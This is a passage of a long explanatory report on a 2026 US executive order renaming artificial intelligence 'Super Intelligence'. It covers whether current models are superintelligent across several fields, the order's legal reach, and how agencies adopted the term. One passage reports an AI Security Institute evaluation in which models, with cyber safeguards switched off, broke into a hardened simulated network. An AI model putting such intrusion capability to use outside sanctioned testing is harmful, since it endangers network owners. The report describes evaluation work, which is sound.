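A more interesting defence is that the label is early rather than wrong. Guy Zidkia, the founder of mylo AI, gave Giella a definition of superintelligence very close to Bostrom's but still welcomed the new name. He said that it creates no technological revolution but "acknowledges the direction of the one already underway". Some of the order's language supports this reading, since it describes systems that "increasingly represent" a new era as they improve.

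The renaming might even help people who worry about superintelligence. They struggled for decades to get politicians to say the word, and now cabinet members have to. The word "super" also prompts people to ask how super, which "artificial" never did. Trump addressed that question in early December, when he praised the name again and added, "Sometimes it might be too super." Dubé expected the public to react similarly, since "super" seemed to him more worrying than "artificial".

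Attention to the name could still weaken the warning. If people hear for several years that their phone's voice assistant is Super Intelligence, they may reasonably conclude that Super Intelligence is nothing to fear. If a company then announced that it was close to building a superintelligence, many listeners would think they already had one. Like the White House's argument, Zidkia's defence fits only the most capable systems.

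Researchers have replaced a term before when its use broadened. By the early 2000s "artificial intelligence" mostly meant programs for particular tasks, so Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and others promoted "artificial general intelligence" for the broader goal of the Dartmouth proposal. Legg later co-wrote the DeepMind paper on levels, which calls the top of its scale "artificial superintelligence". That term is the most practical substitute now, because it is already in use and people are unlikely to apply it to ordinary software such as spam filters. Campaigners could adopt it easily, but older books, open letters and company plans would still say "superintelligence", and readers would have to know which meaning was current when each was written.

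## Whether today's systems are superintelligent

The best AI systems of late 2026 are better than the best people at some kinds of intellectual work and worse at others. They therefore fall short of the standard in Bostrom's definition, the top level of the DeepMind scale and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which all require a system to outperform people at nearly everything.

These definitions all require breadth, so no single result, however spectacular, can show that a system is superintelligent. A system would not qualify if people were still better at a few important kinds of thinking. It must also outperform the best people, not just typical professionals.

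| Field | Latest result | Human comparison | Against the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proofs of famous open problems | Every mathematician who had tried them | Above, on those problems |
| Physics calculations | 49 of 50 right | The experts who set the problems | Equal or above |
| Software | Half of the checkable tasks that take a person 27 hours | Skilled people doing the same tasks | Roughly equal |
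| Medical diagnosis | 83% of very hard cases, against 36% | Generalist physicians | Above generalists, unknown for specialists |
| Computer security | 12 break-ins in 12 attempts | None | Unknown |
| Forecasting | 0.26 points per question behind | Ten professional forecasters | Equal |
| Robot control | 61 successes in 100 attempts | None | Probably below |

### Mathematics and physics

Mathematics has the clearest superhuman results, because solving an open problem means doing something nobody has done. A famous prize problem is whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why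 would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also credit agents with the "dying percolation conjecture." It holds that, in a grid whose links are open or closed at random, there is no endless connected path at the exact density above which one becomes possible. They add that some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

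There is a dispute over how much of the Navier–Stokes proof was the machines' own idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). If Buckmaster is right about the September proof, the agents carried out a human plan faster than any human could have. That would still be superhuman, but in a narrower sense than if they had also come up with the plan.

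A list of solved problems also gives no failure rate, but *TheoPhysEval* measures one for physics. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve each one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web, for under $3 per problem on average, and 46 when it couldn't. The problem it missed both times was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found that the errors were theirs.

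No group of physicists took the test under the same conditions, so the comparison with humans relies on the experts' estimates and those corrections. Chandra and colleagues concluded that the best agents now match world experts at calculation and may have overtaken them. The researchers also call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known technique extends a known result. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers.

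*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported lower scores on a different set of problems. Without tools, the best of the five models tested completed 74% of the 43 problems that altered the theoretical conditions behind a published result. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors and gaps in the argument persisted. Some of the difference in scores may be because *PHYRD* has a marking scheme for each part of a problem, whereas *TheoPhysEval* checks only the final answer.

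### Software

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on software tasks by estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time people need to do the same task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

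A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so the horizon doesn't show that the model is better than that person, let alone better than the best people. A more useful finding for that comparison is that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

The horizons are also rough estimates. The usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

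*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the uncertainty in the human times. It found that the speed of improvement is much better established than the level of the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

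### Medicine, security, forecasting and robots

Microsoft already uses the word "superintelligence" for its work on diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, who had to work without textbooks or colleagues. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports the results of a newer study, published in Science in October 2026, in which the physicians had reference materials. They correctly diagnosed 36% of the very hard cases, compared with 83% for MAI-DxO. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO scored 80%.

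The newer comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. However, the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally send its strangest cases to specialists. The cases were also simulated, so both sides asked questions and ordered tests without examining a patient. MAI-DxO may be better than the best specialists, but Microsoft hasn't shown that.

In computer security, AI models have produced a dramatic result, but there is no human comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success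 took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result still matters, but these conditions make it hard to compare with what people can do. A good team of human hackers might also get into an undefended network with a head start, though probably not for $50. The institute could test this by hiring such a team to attack Zero Energy under the same conditions.

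Of the seven fields, forecasting has the best comparison with humans. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares professional forecasters with bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

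The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. De Neufville now thinks language models are close to competing with the best forecasters, a year after arguing that they couldn't (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Alexander goes further in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and believes the founders of forecasting companies who report large profits. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weaker evidence than the Metaculus contests, because people whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it.

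Forecasting also poses a problem for Bostrom's definition. If the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone could predict, no system can greatly exceed them. A true superintelligence might therefore only match them on some questions.

The weakest result is in robot control. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is surprising for a language model but probably well short of human coordination. The result has limited bearing on the argument because the DeepMind scale leaves out physical tasks and the *Statement on Superintelligence* refers only to cognitive ones.

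### The case that the word already fits

The best case for calling today's systems superintelligent rests on Bostrom's collective form, in which many smaller minds together far outperform any existing group across many general fields. OpenAI's 10,000 agents look much like that. If they all worked for the full 88 hours, they put 880,000 hours into one problem, which is about 100 years of nonstop work and more than any mathematics department could do in four days.

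Today's models also have an impressive range. Chandra and colleagues doubted that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and one model solved nearly all of them. OpenAI's models also break into hardened networks and write software at about the level of skilled professionals. A model that only matched an expert in each of these fields would still have a broader range than any human expert, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. On this view, whether one copy beats the best specialist in every field is the wrong test, because the copies don't work alone.

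There is also some evidence of the feedback Good described in 1965, in which machines help design better machines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it is better evidence that superintelligence is coming soon than that it has arrived.

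The White House's own claim requires less than any of this. Officials who say that frontier systems do "much more than imitate" are using "super" roughly in its everyday sense of extraordinarily good. A system that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations is clearly super in that sense.

The collective argument is more serious, but Bostrom requires a group to come out ahead across many general fields, and the 10,000 agents did so in only one. The other results come from different systems, including a specialised diagnostic system and a collection of purpose-built forecasting bots. More agents also don't always help. When Metaculus combined all 274 of its bots into one team, the team trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question and did far worse than the best ten bots.

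### The case that it doesn't

Nearly all the superhuman results come from tasks where a person or program can check the outcome, such as whether a proof is valid or a break-in succeeded. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones, where people have to judge how good the result is. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they doubt whether success at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of intellectual work.

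The way developers train models may explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can recognise success immediately and easily, such as when a program has to pass a test. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

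Kapoor and colleagues tested frontier agents directly on open-ended work by having them conduct AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. The results date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what the newest models can do.

METR's more recent tests, in November, had similar results. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did see improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

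Chandra and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in agents that could calculate almost anything. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is still interesting. The agents were poor at this, and when asked to suggest new problems, they dwelt on details that a person would find dull. Chandra and colleagues are reporting their experience, not measurements, and say that other researchers may have seen something different. The weakness would help explain why agents have settled famous questions in mathematics but made no notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics, where the hard part is often deciding what to ask.

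Results from ordinary work inside AI companies are also less impressive than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on November 18, covers how its agents perform on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and had a 79% success rate at checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models).

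Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures like these to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Extending METR's trend gives an expected horizon of 26.7 hours for September at an 80% success rate. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the real horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one inside Google (about 9 minutes).

The 80% standard makes the difference look especially large. At a success rate near half, OpenAI's agents manage tasks of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's latest horizon. Some of the remaining gap may not reflect ability, because real tasks are sometimes impossible as set, and a good benchmark leaves those out. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models could be ahead. But even a tenfold gap suggests that benchmark tasks are tidier than the work people do, and a superintelligence should be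 able to cope with untidy work.

OpenAI's plans support the same conclusion. In an earlier post with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. If OpenAI already had a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, it would have little reason to leave those jobs to people, except as a safety measure.

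A good reply to the argument about checkable work is that checking an answer can be easy even when finding it takes great originality. Anyone with the right software can now confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, but that doesn't mean finding it was routine. So the chasm doesn't show that AI lacks creativity, only that its superiority is uneven. That is enough to conclude that today's systems aren't superintelligent under a definition that requires superiority at nearly everything.

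On the evidence up to early December 2026, no public system meets the DeepMind standard or the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bostrom's 1998 definition is even harder to meet, and it includes general wisdom and social skills, which none of the seven fields tests.

### What would settle the question

The DeepMind standard is the easiest to turn into a test. One system would have to outperform the leading people in every field across a wide sample of non-physical fields. Some of the tasks would have to be new, because the scale includes the ability to learn new skills. The tasks would also include judging research and writing research papers that expert reviewers preferred, in a blind comparison, to those of the best human scientists. If people kept winning at either task, the system would fail.

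Bostrom's definition also requires the system to outperform humans by a wide margin, but it doesn't specify how much counts as "greatly". Two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system qualified. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is similarly imprecise because it uses the terms "significantly" and "essentially all". A legislature that wanted to ban superintelligence would have to choose a margin and a list of tasks.

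Testing the collective argument requires a contest between groups. A large team of agents and a leading research institute could each spend a year on the same broad brief, choosing their own problems, and judges could then compare the results without knowing who had produced them. The agents would have to win clearly in several unrelated fields, because a win in mathematics alone would only confirm what the proofs of 2026 have already shown.

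Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers start to accept the agents' papers, the case against calling AI systems superintelligent will lose some of its best evidence, though the agents would then only match competent researchers.

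## What the order changes in law and what it leaves alone

The order borrows an existing statutory definition, so the new label's legal meaning does not depend on what today's models can do. The label's effect depends on which documents use it and how far a president's authority extends.

### Which documents have to change

Agencies must use the new terms in a list of documents that ends with a catch-all for other "non-statutory materials", according to *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026). The catch-all covers nearly everything an agency writes, including job adverts and training slides. It probably covers new regulations too, because agencies write them, even though they have the force of law.

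Agencies must make the change to the maximum extent the law allows, a standard condition in executive orders. Stanciuc took it as an admission that the order may not reach very far. Such wording also helps protect an order in court. In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld a similarly worded order by President George W. Bush on construction projects. The judges reasoned that if a statute stopped an agency from doing what Bush had asked, the order required the agency to follow the statute.

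For example, Congress created and named the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Officials can write on a website that the committee advises the president on SI, but they can't change its legal name.

Other laws generally require an agency that proposes a regulation to consider the relevant comments it receives, whatever vocabulary the public uses. So although the rule against acknowledging the old terms seems to let an official return a letter about AI unread, it does not let an agency do the same with these comments, which would be the most serious case.

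The exemption for older documents covers earlier presidential actions and other historical records, as well as contracts, grants and regulations. Trump's July 2025 order on exporting AI technology therefore keeps "AI" in its title (Ballotpedia, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). The exemption also saves agencies a lot of slow work, because most existing regulations can change only after an agency publishes a proposal and invites comments. The State Department's own instructions also leave legal language and historical records alone, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

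Trump's orders normally end with general provisions. Those in his June order on frontier models, printed in the Federal Register, are typical and preserve the legal authority of each agency and its head. Such provisions usually add that the order creates no right enforceable in court, which leaves enforcement to officials' superiors. Under provisions like these, a citizen couldn't sue the Department of Agriculture for writing "AI" on a web page, and a supplier couldn't use the order to escape a contract.

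### What the definition covers

The statutory definition of artificial intelligence is in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes. The section is part of the chapter on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The first of the definition's two sentences covers any "machine-based system" that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The second describes how such systems work.

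An ordinary spam filter can satisfy both sentences. Many filters learn from mail that people have already sorted. Suppose half of incoming mail is junk, and the word "prize" appears in 20% of junk messages but only 1% of genuine ones. A message containing "prize" then has a probability of 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, of being junk. The filter does similar arithmetic for other words, combines the results into a score, and diverts the message if the score is high enough.

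| Words of the definition | What the spam filter does |
|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | Keeps out junk and lets genuine mail through, as its owner wants |
| "predictions, recommendations or decisions" | Predicts whether a message is junk and decides where to put it |
| "real or virtual environments" | Changes what appears in the inbox |
| "machine and human-based inputs" | Takes in messages, and users' clicks on "report spam" |
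| "abstract such perceptions into models" | Learns how common each word is in junk and in genuine mail |
| "use model inference to formulate options" | Calculates a score for each new message |

Congress almost certainly did not intend the second sentence, which refers to systems that perceive "real and virtual" environments, to cover only systems that perceive both. Read literally, the phrase could exclude a spam filter, which perceives only a virtual environment, but it would also exclude most chatbots.

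The definition's scope depends on whether its second sentence sets requirements or just describes typical systems. If the first sentence is enough, a thermostat qualifies, because it decides when to switch on the heating and so influences a real room. If a system must also meet the second sentence, the spam filter still qualifies but a simple thermostat does not, because it doesn't build a model from what it senses. Wiley Rein's summary for clients gave only the first sentence, but President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which borrowed the same definition, repeated both. The stricter reading is more natural, because Congress presumably included the second sentence for a reason.

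The definition begins with the words "In this chapter", so by itself it governs only the laws on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which set up research institutes, an advisory committee, and programmes at agencies such as the National Science Foundation. It became more widely used because people cited it elsewhere. Trump cited it in January 2025, in the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and again in September 2026 to define "Super Intelligence".

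Congress had already defined AI differently in section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, that year's law on defence policy. The 2019 definition includes:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication
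- systems whose designers meant them to think or act like a human
- techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- systems whose designers meant them to act rationally, such as a robot that plans how to reach a goal

A system needs to fit only one of these descriptions. The spam filter fits the first because it learns. The two federal definitions overlap heavily but don't match. ELIZA, a 1960s program, imitated a psychotherapist by following rules its programmer wrote by hand. It would count as AI under the 2019 definition because its programmer designed it to talk like a person. It would probably fail the stricter reading of section 9401(3) because it learned no model from data, in which case it would not be Super Intelligence under the order.

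### Why a president can't amend a statute

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law. A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Changing even one word of a law takes the same steps.

The Supreme Court has enforced this limit against presidents. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In 1996 Congress passed a law letting the president cancel individual spending items after signing a bill. The Court struck it down in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) and said that nothing in the Constitution authorises a president "to enact, to amend, or to repeal statutes".

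A president can still influence how agencies interpret a law, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If an agency argued that "artificial intelligence" in a statute now meant only very powerful systems, a court would decide for itself whether that reading was correct.

Trump handled an earlier renaming similarly. In September 2025 he let the Department of Defense use "Department of War" as a secondary title. The statutory name would remain in force until Congress changed it, and Trump gave the secretary 60 days to recommend how to make the change permanent. Renaming the Gulf of Mexico was easier because a 1947 law lets the Secretary of the Interior and the Board on Geographic Names decide which place names federal agencies use, whereas no official has a similar power over the names of technologies.

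### Five documents after the order

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI, and it relies on the 2019 definition of AI. An agency can now put "SI" in the heading of its inventory web page, but it still has to list the same systems. An official who followed the order's definition instead could mistakenly leave out a chatbot that runs on hand-written rules, like ELIZA.

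Suppose that a company signed a contract in 2025 to supply document-sorting software to an agency, and promised to give notice before adding any artificial intelligence. The order doesn't change that promise. But suppose the agency extends the contract in 2027 and adds a clause requiring security tests for "SI". Courts usually presume that different words in the same document mean different things, so the company could argue that "SI" must mean something more powerful and that an ordinary AI feature needs notice but no security test. That argument should fail if the new clause includes the order's definition, but it might succeed if the clause leaves "SI" undefined.

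Wiley Rein expects the new term to appear in solicitations, which are agencies' invitations to companies to bid for work. This is probably where the order will affect outsiders most directly, because bidders have to answer the agency's questions. If a form asks bidders to list every product containing SI, a company selling email software should list its spam filter. A salesperson who knew only the researchers' meaning of the term would honestly write "none", and the agency might later accuse the company of hiding something. A line in the form citing section 9401(3) would prevent the mistake.

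California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines its own terms, and it limits "frontier model" to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, far more than a spam filter needs. Executive Order 14434 changes none of this, because it addresses federal agencies, and a president can't override a state law by changing the words those agencies use. Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI framework was a more serious threat to state laws because it told federal officials to challenge some of them, but those challenges succeed only if a court agrees.

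Many companies base their internal rules on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The order doesn't bind the organisations that publish the standard or the companies that follow it. Replacing "AI" with "SI" throughout a company's compliance manual would probably do harm, because auditors would be comparing the manual with a standard that uses the old term. The company would do better to add a note telling staff that "SI" in a federal document means AI unless the document defines it differently. The note needs that exception because, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or operational one.

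### Whether anything of substance changes

Dickey, a privacy and AI lawyer at Dykema, describes the immediate change as linguistic. The law firm Wiley Rein also says the order changes terminology but not the scope of federal law. On this point, the lawyers agree with people who call the order purely cosmetic.

Much of the law that governs AI supports that view, because it never mentions the technology. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. For those prosecutions, the Federal Register text cites the ordinary statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers commits the same crime whether the indictment refers to AI, SI or "a computer program".

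Wiley Rein warns that as more documents accumulate, federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards, corporate governance frameworks and compliance programmes. Dickey adds vendor questionnaires, the forms companies use to ask suppliers about their products. Law firms make money from clients who worry about such things, so a little scepticism is fair. But the contract and the solicitation above show how a dispute could start without anyone behaving unreasonably. The risk comes from using the new term without defining it, as thousands of officials will do in the documents they write.

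Searching for records will also get harder. A journalist who asks an agency for its 2027 emails about "artificial intelligence" will need its staff to search for "Super Intelligence" as well. The abbreviation "SI" already stands for the International System of Units, the modern metric system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is responsible for those units in the United States and also develops the government's voluntary AI standards, so a search of its documents for "SI" will return many results about measurement.

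The order creates paperwork problems, but it gives nobody a new right and makes nothing illegal. A careful drafter can avoid most of these problems with one sentence. A larger legal change would require a new statutory definition.

### Kratsios's sixty days

The order requires Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a definition of the new term. According to Edwards, the proposal must also assess whether the new definition should expand or replace the current one, identify any conforming amendments (changes to other laws to keep them consistent), and recommend further action by the president.

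His 60 days ended on Saturday, November 28, 2026. By December 5, there was no public sign of a proposal or of a bill to enact one.

A draft may well exist, and Kratsios may have met the deadline. He had to send the draft to the president, who can keep it private or ask for changes. Executive orders carry no penalty for lateness, but Kratsios has a good record. Trump's January 2025 order gave him and other officials 180 days to produce an AI action plan, and the White House published it on day 181.

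Wiley Rein thought the proposal would probably be based on the themes of his speech to the UN Security Council, which included economic growth, model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement against harmful uses. His views on these topics concern how governments should treat the technology, and they give little idea of how broadly he would define it. Someone who shared all of them could want a definition that covers every spam filter, or one that covers only a handful of frontier models.

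### What a new definition would do to older laws

Kratsios's simplest option is to keep the meaning and change the words. Congress did this in 2010 with Rosa's Law, which replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in several federal health, education and labour laws. The law stated that the new wording wasn't meant to change eligibility and that states didn't have to change their own laws. A similar bill could put "Super Intelligence" into the statutes with very little legal effect.

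If Congress renamed "artificial intelligence" in section 9401, it would also need to change the section's definition of machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence". Otherwise, that definition would rely on a term the chapter no longer defined. The chapter also includes an "Artificial Intelligence Center" at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and research institutes with "Artificial Intelligence" in their names, and someone would have to decide what to call them.

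An expanded definition could let agencies spend research money on technologies that the current one leaves out, but probably not many, because the current one already covers spam filters.

A narrower definition would have much larger effects. Congress could limit "Super Intelligence" to the most capable systems, roughly as Ted Lieu, the California congressman, said he expected it to. The name would then fit the technology better, and officials could stop applying it to mail-sorting software. But if the narrow definition replaced the old one, a programme that Congress had set up for AI in general might lose its authority to fund work on less capable systems. A university team using modest software to predict crop disease, for example, could become ineligible for a programme that had funded it the year before. Congress could avoid this by adding the narrow term and keeping "artificial intelligence"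 in existing law, but that would abandon Trump's aim of replacing the old name.

Other laws use the definition too. Wiley Rein expects that a change could affect how the term applies under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on computer chips and research, and under the laws authorising federal work on AI standards. The effect would depend on a rule of interpretation that the Supreme Court described in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019). Courts generally read a citation to a particular section of another statute as adopting that section as it stood when the citing statute was enacted, but they normally read a reference to a general body of law as meaning the law in force when a case arises.

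A 2022 law that cites section 9401(3) by number would therefore presumably keep the old meaning, even if Congress rewrote the section in 2027. Courts might apply the new meaning if the law's text or purpose supported it. The surest solution is for Congress to specify, in the new law's conforming amendments, which older references should change. The 2019 defence definition would stay the same unless Congress amended it separately, because it doesn't cite section 9401.

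State laws that cite the federal definition raise a similar problem. Courts in many states read such a citation as referring to the federal text as it stood when the legislature passed the law, partly because Congress would otherwise change state law whenever it amended the definition. A state could then keep applying a definition that no longer appeared in the U.S. Code.

Congress would also have other definitions to weigh against Kratsios's. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. If Congress passed that bill and also adopted the order's current definition, a company could legally sell the government "Super Intelligence" but would commit a crime by developing "artificial superintelligence."

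## How far the new name has spread

The State Department began using the new name a week before the executive order was issued. On September 22, shortly after Trump's UN speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, sent an email headed "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI" to the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which runs the US missions to the UN and other international bodies. Drager told staff to change every reference to artificial intelligence in their documents and positions, and said they would use "SI" in "all remarks, positions and press elements". ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reports that the Associated Press (AP) obtained the email the next day. American representatives used the new term at the Security Council the same day. Trump had announced an "AI Force" the weekend before, and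 AP thought it would probably have to be renamed the "SI Force".

AP couldn't tell whether other parts of the department had received the same instruction. Four weeks later, on October 20, DiMolfetta and Heckman reported on an internal cable that applies the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles across the department. The cable exempts legal language and historical records, much as the order does.

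Official titles may differ between documents. In an April 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told federal agencies to keep or appoint chief AI officers. The order doesn't change the wording of older documents like this one, so the same official could be a chief SI officer in the State Department's directory and a chief AI officer in the memo.

### Other federal agencies

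The Justice Department followed on October 6, when acting Deputy Attorney General Trent McCotter told employees to use the new term in public communications, policy documents and other official records. His memo extends the change to court filings "when appropriate", according to *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Goudsward, 2026). Government lawyers will need the discretion this qualification gives them, because they must keep the original wording when they quote a statute or a company's contract, and a judge may dislike a brief that uses two names for the same software.

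The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been more cautious. According to Wiley Rein, it posted a notice on its website that it "is working to update its communications" to include the new term. NIST has more reason than most agencies to move slowly, because companies in many countries use its voluntary AI standards and would have to work out whether the new wording changed their content.

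The Pentagon made the most visible change. On November 13 it announced that it had renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Defense officials had set up the office in 2021, so they could rename it without Congress, but several defense laws passed since then still use the old name. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts thought the new term more aspirational than accurate.

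The administration has also used the name for new projects. Giella lists a competition for children and a Super Intelligence Task Force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and has issued guidance on compliance. The name is easiest to apply to a new body, which has no old letterhead, website or legal history.

Existing websites use the new name less consistently. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, the State Department calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. When the Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Even so, Giella thinks officials have mostly complied.

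The old term probably remains on the two pages for different reasons. Someone at the State Department may not have finished editing. Scientists usually name the research projects they propose, so officials have much less say over the names on the Energy Department's list than over the wording of their own announcement. One project on the list is called AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, which would become SXIS under the new term.

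The White House was also still using the old name on October 8, the day Trump posted on Truth Social that it considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of the "highly accepted" new term "THE ENEMY!" Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, found for the news site Axios that the White House's site AI.gov still used "AI" that day and that the web page of its science office still referred to artificial intelligence. But when an Axios reporter asked the chatbot on America.gov about AI, it replied that the executive branch now says Super Intelligence and that the reporter had used an older term.

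### Congress, the courts and California

Congress can choose its own term for the technology, and its members have shown little interest in switching. Ted Lieu, the California congressman who wants to reserve "SI" for the most capable models, went as far as to "guarantee" that Congress wouldn't use it for AI in general from next year. One member can't guarantee that, but a bill to change the statutory term would probably need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so a minority of senators could block it.

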